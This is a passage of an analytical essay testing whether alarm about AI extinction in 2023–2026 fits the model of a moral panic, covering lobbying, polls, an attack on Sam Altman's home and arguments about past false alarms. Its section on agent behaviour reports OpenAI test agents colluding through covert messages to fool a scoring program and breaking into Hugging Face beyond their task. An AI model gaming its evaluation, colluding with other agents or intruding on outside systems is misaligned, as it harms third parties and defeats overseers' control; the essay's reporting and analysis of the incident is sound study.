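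The column also describes OpenAI's lobbying, which is better evidence of what the company wanted from governments. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for the most advanced AI, and lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm, provided it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor, but readers can check these claims against public records. The claims support the suspicion that OpenAI preferred lenient rules, and fit less well with the idea that it warned of extinction to obtain strict rules that would shut out its rivals.

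That idea has supporters in the American government. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who thinks the rules would protect the leading companies and describes a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". President Trump thinks the rules would ruin those companies. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reproduces posts in which he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Either could be right, depending on the rule, so a general claim that the labs profit from regulation is not informative unless it specifies the regulation.

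Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that might reach a trillion dollars, and investors who pay such prices expect an extraordinarily powerful technology. Coxon had insisted that the warning was no marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. The share sales give the companies a reason to talk up their products, but Serazio doesn't show that any investor paid more because of a warning. His own research even provides evidence against his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials offer help with book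 clubs, fan letters and eulogies. When the companies pay for advertising, they seem to prefer making AI look useful and familiar.

The science writer Philip Ball places the blame further back. He argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of exceptionally clever men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so interviewers now defer to them. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball's complaint about that interview is fair, because viewers needed to hear how Hinton had reached the figure. But Ball says he objects to the framing, not the probabilities, so his complaint can't settle whether the figure is too high. He also thinks the industry now believes its own story, which makes deliberate deception less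 likely. His list of earlier warnings begins with a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did not run an AI company.

*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out another difficulty for the marketing theory, which is that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind warn of extinction but most executives of the largest technology companies play the risk down. Huang calls the risks overblown, although Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on and would gain from anything that increased demand for them. The post concludes that the lab leaders are probably sincere. This is reasonable but uncertain, since a young company that needs investors might gain from alarm in a way an established one would not. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. ABC News reported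 that share prices slipped the following Monday because investors expected lower demand for chips and building materials. One morning's trading proves little, but it shows that alarm can cost the industry money when it comes with a proposal to slow down.

### The AI labs as villains

Some people who fear extinction blame the companies more than the technology. At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found a document that called for killing AI chief executives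 and their investors and listed names and addresses. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that he had written of "our impending extinction" and that nobody was hurt. He faces federal charges and a state charge of attempted murder, and is presumed innocent. In July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details had emerged about his mental health.

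A few days before the attack, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence. The two crimes are not evidence for or against the risk of extinction, and they don't show that opponents of AI generally approve of violence.

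The reaction online does show some of the hostility that Cohen described. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, quotes comments on Instagram and TikTok that called for the suspect's release or complained that Altman wasn't scared enough. The commenters treated Altman as a type of person who deserved whatever happened to him. But a handful of comments cannot show how common that view is.

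Altman suggested on his blog that a *New Yorker* investigation published that week had contributed to the attack. Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) calls this suggestion unsubstantiated. The *New Yorker* article quoted people who described him as "unconstrained by truth". This was harsh, but it concerned what one man had said and done, and Altman could dispute the testimony. The same applies to complaints about OpenAI's lobbying. Criticism becomes stereotyping when people take someone's job as proof of bad character, or hold anyone connected with AI responsible for a few executives' decisions.

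Hostility to data centres is much more widespread than hostility to Altman. In *Beware the moral panic over AI data centers*, a newspaper column from August 2026, Goldberg cites Cohen's book and calls the hostility to data centres a moral panic. His evidence includes a poll in which more people would accept a nuclear power station or steel factory near their homes than a data centre. He also quotes Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, whose technology correspondent compared data centres to "neurons of the Antichrist". Goldberg concedes that data centres use a lot of water, can raise electricity bills and are ugly. He adds that someone worried about losing a job to AI has some reason to take it out on them.

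The talk of the Antichrist is a good example of demonisation. The poll is weaker evidence, because a steel factory usually employs far more people than a data centre, and a town might sensibly prefer it. To show disproportion, Goldberg would have to compare what residents believe about a data centre's water and electricity use with what it actually uses. He also writes that people in a moral panic can't recognise it until it is over, which leaves them no way to answer the charge. Luccioni and LaCroix use the same theory, but they regard local opposition to data centres as a reaction to real problems and fear of a runaway machine as the panic.

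A company like OpenAI makes a poor folk devil in Cohen's sense, because it has the power and public voice that he thought a suitable enemy lacks. Altman's blog post appeared within hours of the attack and reached the national press. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who support certain AI regulations. McRobbie and Thornton described later folk devils whose allies could win them a hearing, but OpenAI has the means to influence elections.

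People connected with the industry can still be stereotyped and attacked, and the less powerful ones are easier to reach. A city councillor has much less protection than a company. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention that someone painted "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal. Vandals who don't distinguish a research institute from a data-centre operator are treating AI as a single enemy.

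### The safety advocates as villains

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, responded to the April attack by criticising the way people talk about AI. He told the *San Francisco Standard*, in remarks that Angelo quotes, that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". At one extreme, he said, people expect a life of leisure in beachside homes, and at the other, "the doomers" have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". His description of the doomers fits Harper's fatalists, but not the advocates who campaign for a treaty.

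Lehane's own employer had helped to spread the idea he was complaining about when Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023. The seaside hoteliers of 1964 had also turned against the alarm once it threatened their trade. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* applied Lehane's word to the executives themselves, arguing that their warnings had always been partly a sales tactic.

Others went further than Lehane. Wright quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who called the attack "the logical outcome" of a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Weiss-Blatt read the suspect's Discord posts and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. Her claim is about one man, and others can check it against his posts. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blames an entire movement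 and calls the attackers its "followers". It also counts a second incident near Altman's home that weekend as part of the same wave, as headlines in 1964 did with unrelated deaths. Platformer reported that OpenAI had called the second incident, a shooting, unrelated.

Wright argues that writers are not morally responsible when a reader commits a crime they neither urged nor intended, but that it is still fair to ask whether certain kinds of speech make such crimes more likely. These accusations treat the two questions as one. In this case, he saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight as a cause than the suspect's possible belief that rich men like Brockman had blocked a political solution. Wright offers this as speculation, and Krishnan's explanation is no better supported.

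After Coxon resigned in September, the blame shifted to him as an individual. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, describes him as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had formed his opinions before joining the labs and chose when to leave for effect. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with the full range of human mental abilities.) Goertzel, who works on AI himself, reports that Coxon was a fellow at a London college for political technology in 2021. He also cites a report that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that supports effective altruism, though he says he couldn't confirm the amount. These details matter if audiences believed that Coxon was unconcerned until he worked at the labs, but they don't bear on whether his warning is correct, because people who think a technology is dangerous have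 an obvious reason to study it.

Goertzel accepts that Coxon is technically skilled and seems sincere, but he also resorts to guilt by association. He brings up Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive who supported effective altruism, warns that it would be unfair to judge the whole movement by him, and then says the connection is no coincidence. Coxon gave up money by leaving, which weakens the simplest attack on his motives, that he wanted money. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

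Trump made the broadest accusation on 14 September. In a post that ABC News reproduces, he wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes another post in which he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots "marching into our Cities". Two days earlier, Amodei's essay had described a different danger, a swarm of AI agents that might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump grouped these warnings with climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into his links with Russia. Cohen labelled this habit "It's Not Only This".

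"Hoax" is a stronger charge than "moral panic". In a moral panic, as Cohen uses the term, the feared thing can exist and the people who fear it can be honest, whereas in a hoax someone knows the story is false. Basu reports that Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and that he and his fellow podcast hosts suggested the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the elections. Campaigners do coordinate and receive money from donors, as Weiss-Blatt documented. But to establish a hoax, Trump or Sacks would have to show that the people giving the warnings don't believe what they are saying, and even Goertzel, a hostile critic, thinks Coxon is sincere.

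Safety advocates fit Cohen's description of a folk devil somewhat better than the companies do. They have less money than the labs, and the president of the United States has accused them of conspiracy. According to Platformer, OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of one non-profit advocate who supported a California transparency bill. But the advocates also have donors, access to television and, since September, the public support of several chief executives. The public also does not see them as the threat. In a survey cited by Platformer, most voters thought that AI was advancing too quickly, which is a large part of the advocates' own message.

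## How safety advocates answer, and what the evidence shows

### Do past panics predict this one?

Andreessen, Mueller and Lewis all argue from earlier alarms that came to nothing. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI risk, replied to this kind of argument in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He called it the "coffeepocalypse" argument, after a series of posts he had just read about rulers who once feared coffee. He parodied it with the claim that, because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish too.

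Alexander then considers a stronger version of the argument, in which the coffee story reminds readers of many other false alarms, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people also ignored real dangers for too long, including tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. The reminder helps only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this or could. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out the chain reaction, but this shows only that one expert was wrong once.

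How a critic found an example also affects its strength as evidence. A case drawn at random from all past alarms would be slight evidence, but one that a critic went looking for is almost no evidence, since everybody already knew that false alarms happen. A collection of warnings that look foolish today will leave out the early warnings about asbestos, which were correct. Such collections even include some warnings that succeeded. As one reader commented on Astral Codex Ten, people now cite the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug as needless expert worries, although governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone and companies spent heavily on repairing their software. Another reader had expected serious damage from the many small businesses that did nothing about Y2K, but it never came, so part of that alarm may have been excessive.

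A hypothetical example shows how much the omissions matter. Suppose a critic lists 19 alarms, all false. If the list leaves out one justified warning, then 1 in 20 alarms was justified, and someone who knew nothing else about a new alarm should give it a 5 per cent chance of being justified. If the same list leaves out 19 justified warnings, the chance is 50 per cent. Even a 5 per cent chance of extinction is large, because with about eight billion people alive it amounts to an average of 400 million deaths. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) applies similar reasoning to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, arguing that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the bar for taking it seriously.

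Critics can answer that the 5 per cent comes from the wrong comparison. Most old alarms were about things like coffee or comic books, and a "justified" one meant that some harm occurred, not that humanity ended. Very few past alarms were about extinction, and none of those has come true so far. This is a good objection, and it means the 5 per cent can't be applied to AI.

But a handful of false alarms can't establish that the chance is close to zero. If there had been ten extinction alarms, again an invented number, and all had been false, Laplace's rule of succession would give the next one a chance of (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8 per cent, of being true. The rule assumes that every success rate is equally likely at the start. Because humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, a critic could reasonably start with a much lower estimate, which would make the result much lower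 too. The record also can't include an extinction alarm that came true, because nobody would be left to count it. The answer therefore depends mostly on what each side assumed beforehand, and to get further they have to look at AI itself.

### Is the alarm out of proportion?

Waddington asked for a measure of the threat, and for AI the two candidates are expert estimates and the behaviour of existing systems.

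Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade is the best-known recent estimate. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* describes it as his personal odds, and points out that lab employees work with new models weeks before the public sees them, which is a reason to listen to him. But people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so the views of safety teams are not a fair sample of the profession. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Both figures are judgements, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate, but they show that the worry is common among people who understand the technology.

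The behaviour of AI systems is better evidence than opinion. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned.

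OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises and meant each agent to work alone. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given these. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them, so they organised a joint effort to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own exercises to collect information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although their reasoning showed that they recognised that the attack was outside their task. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to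 defeat.

This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals and that people control it. For several days, hundreds of agents pursued an aim that no person had given them and worked around the barriers meant to keep them apart. Philosophers can argue over whether this counts as having a goal, but the effect on Hugging Face was the same either way.

The incident doesn't establish that AI could cause extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary published under the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. To kill everyone, a system would need the physical means, some aim that the killing served, and the ability to carry on while people tried to stop it. The break-in is evidence that developers can lose control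 of their agents for a time, but it provides little evidence about whether a system would meet those conditions.

The investigation's agreed scope also left out two of the most relevant questions: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks investigators should establish both after such an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so this was not an isolated event. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they call "often-unreliable".

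Luccioni and LaCroix read the break-in as a failure of corporate security. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's failings look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology, when familiar rules on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility would have covered them. METR's account gives them some support, because the agents communicated through a shared software store that its makers had not designed to keep users apart. The safety advocates' reading is compatible with this one, since OpenAI can be at fault for weak isolation even if its agents did something nobody asked them to do. On both readings, OpenAI should be held accountable for what its agents do.

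### Is it industry marketing?

The theory that extinction warnings are a sales technique best explains warnings from people who have something to sell. Even Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have given the same warning. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Bengio is a university professor. One of Alexander's readers thought that high-status people who know little about a subject often start panics, but that this explanation "falls flat" for Hinton, Russell and Bengio.

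In October 2026 Bengio went further, publishing an article titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If safety staff followed this advice, the labs would lose the employees who help them persuade governments and customers that they are careful. The article is therefore hard to interpret as marketing for the labs.

Outsiders can have other motives, such as attention or research grants, and they can be honest but mistaken. Their independence removes one reason to doubt them, but it does not add evidence about the risk. It also does not show that the executives are sincere, since Altman could repeat for commercial reasons a warning that Bengio gives sincerely. Another of Alexander's readers defended suspicion as a rule of thumb, arguing that most threats turn out to be empty when the people who announce them stand to gain. That rule is sensible when listeners cannot check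 the claim. It gives them a reason to discount Altman's warning, but it hardly applies to Bengio's.

The public is divided on whether the warnings are sincere. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico in which about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent called the warnings marketing. If the warnings are marketing, they have not won the companies much public trust. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Investors might react differently, but these polls did not cover them.

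### Does it distract from present harms?

Luccioni and LaCroix, as well as Kayser-Bril, say that talk of extinction draws attention away from other problems. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors, who write from the other political direction, say the same. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction has that effect on ordinary readers.

The researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines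 in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the results. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly.

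One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a chance result or two is likely, so their overall conclusion seems right.

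Some safety advocates claim more than this. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

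The critics' complaint is largely about institutions, and the experiments cannot test it. A reader can rate two dangers as high, but a legislative committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for data protection, and a foundation that funds work on one danger has less money for the other. The participants also saw only a few headlines in one sitting, not three years of coverage. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to compare hearings, bills and grants before and after the alarm grew. The result might not favour the critics, because hearings prompted by fear of extinction could also produce rules on present harms.

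Warnings of extinction may also affect the public less than both sides assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns centred on extinction had not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health raises people's concern more. They wrote ten months before Coxon's resignation, which drew far more attention than the campaigns they had studied.

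### The five criteria, 2023–2026

The polls here are all American, so they leave open how far the alarm fits Cohen's model elsewhere.

Polls find widespread concern. The London firm Public First conducted the Politico poll online among 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026. It found that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The interviews began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, so alarm was unusually high. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of those people may think extinction very unlikely but still be concerned because it would be so terrible.

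The concern may also be shallow. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. Of these voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. People in a panic would presumably rank it higher. No later poll shows whether voters ranked it higher after September.

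The hostility criterion fits in part. Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", and 45 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had no trust at all in the companies' leaders. But distrust is milder than moral outrage, and most people want safety rules rather than punishment. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

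There is wide agreement that government should act, but much less about the danger itself. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Influential people are also split. Cruz and Sanders are alarmed, while the president calls the danger a hoax. Support for stopping development depends on which options a poll offers. When Politico's pollsters offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48 per cent chose the pause. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, 47 per cent chose that, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. This consensus is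 much weaker than the one among newspapers in 1964.

Nobody can yet say whether the alarm as a whole is disproportionate, because the experts disagree, as they did in Ungar's cases. But the 17 per cent of the public who see destruction as almost certain are far more alarmed than the median researcher, who puts the chance at 5 per cent. By contrast, voters who think extinction is likely but don't treat it as an important issue are reacting too little by their own standards, which is closer to what Cohen called denial than to panic.

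Critics have been least careful about volatility. Hammer claimed a "sea change in less than a year" by comparing the Politico poll on extinction with a December 2025 poll on data centres. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in *AI threatens humanity's future* had already found that 61 per cent of respondents thought AI posed risks to humanity.

The best evidence of change comes from surveys that repeatedly ask whether people are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, and YouGov (2023) put the figure at 43 per cent that November. A survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, put it at 36 per cent. YouGov found that the share rose again during 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports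 that between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent.

Concern dipped after 2023 and then recovered, mostly on one side of politics. Attention looked more like a panic, with an enormous surge in September 2026. Concern about AI in general, much of it about jobs, has also grown over several years, as McClain and Park (2026) found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) put the share who think so at 64 per cent. A classic panic would have faded between 2023 and 2026. The September surge is too recent to judge.

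It is also doubtful that this alarm has a folk devil. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own, so AI acting on its own is not the main fear. "Humans using AI" is too vague to be a stereotype, since it could mean terrorists, governments or the companies. The company leaders can defend themselves, and the safety advocates are villains mainly to the president, his advisers and parts of the industry, whereas in 1964 the newspapers, the police and the magistrates all agreed on the villain.
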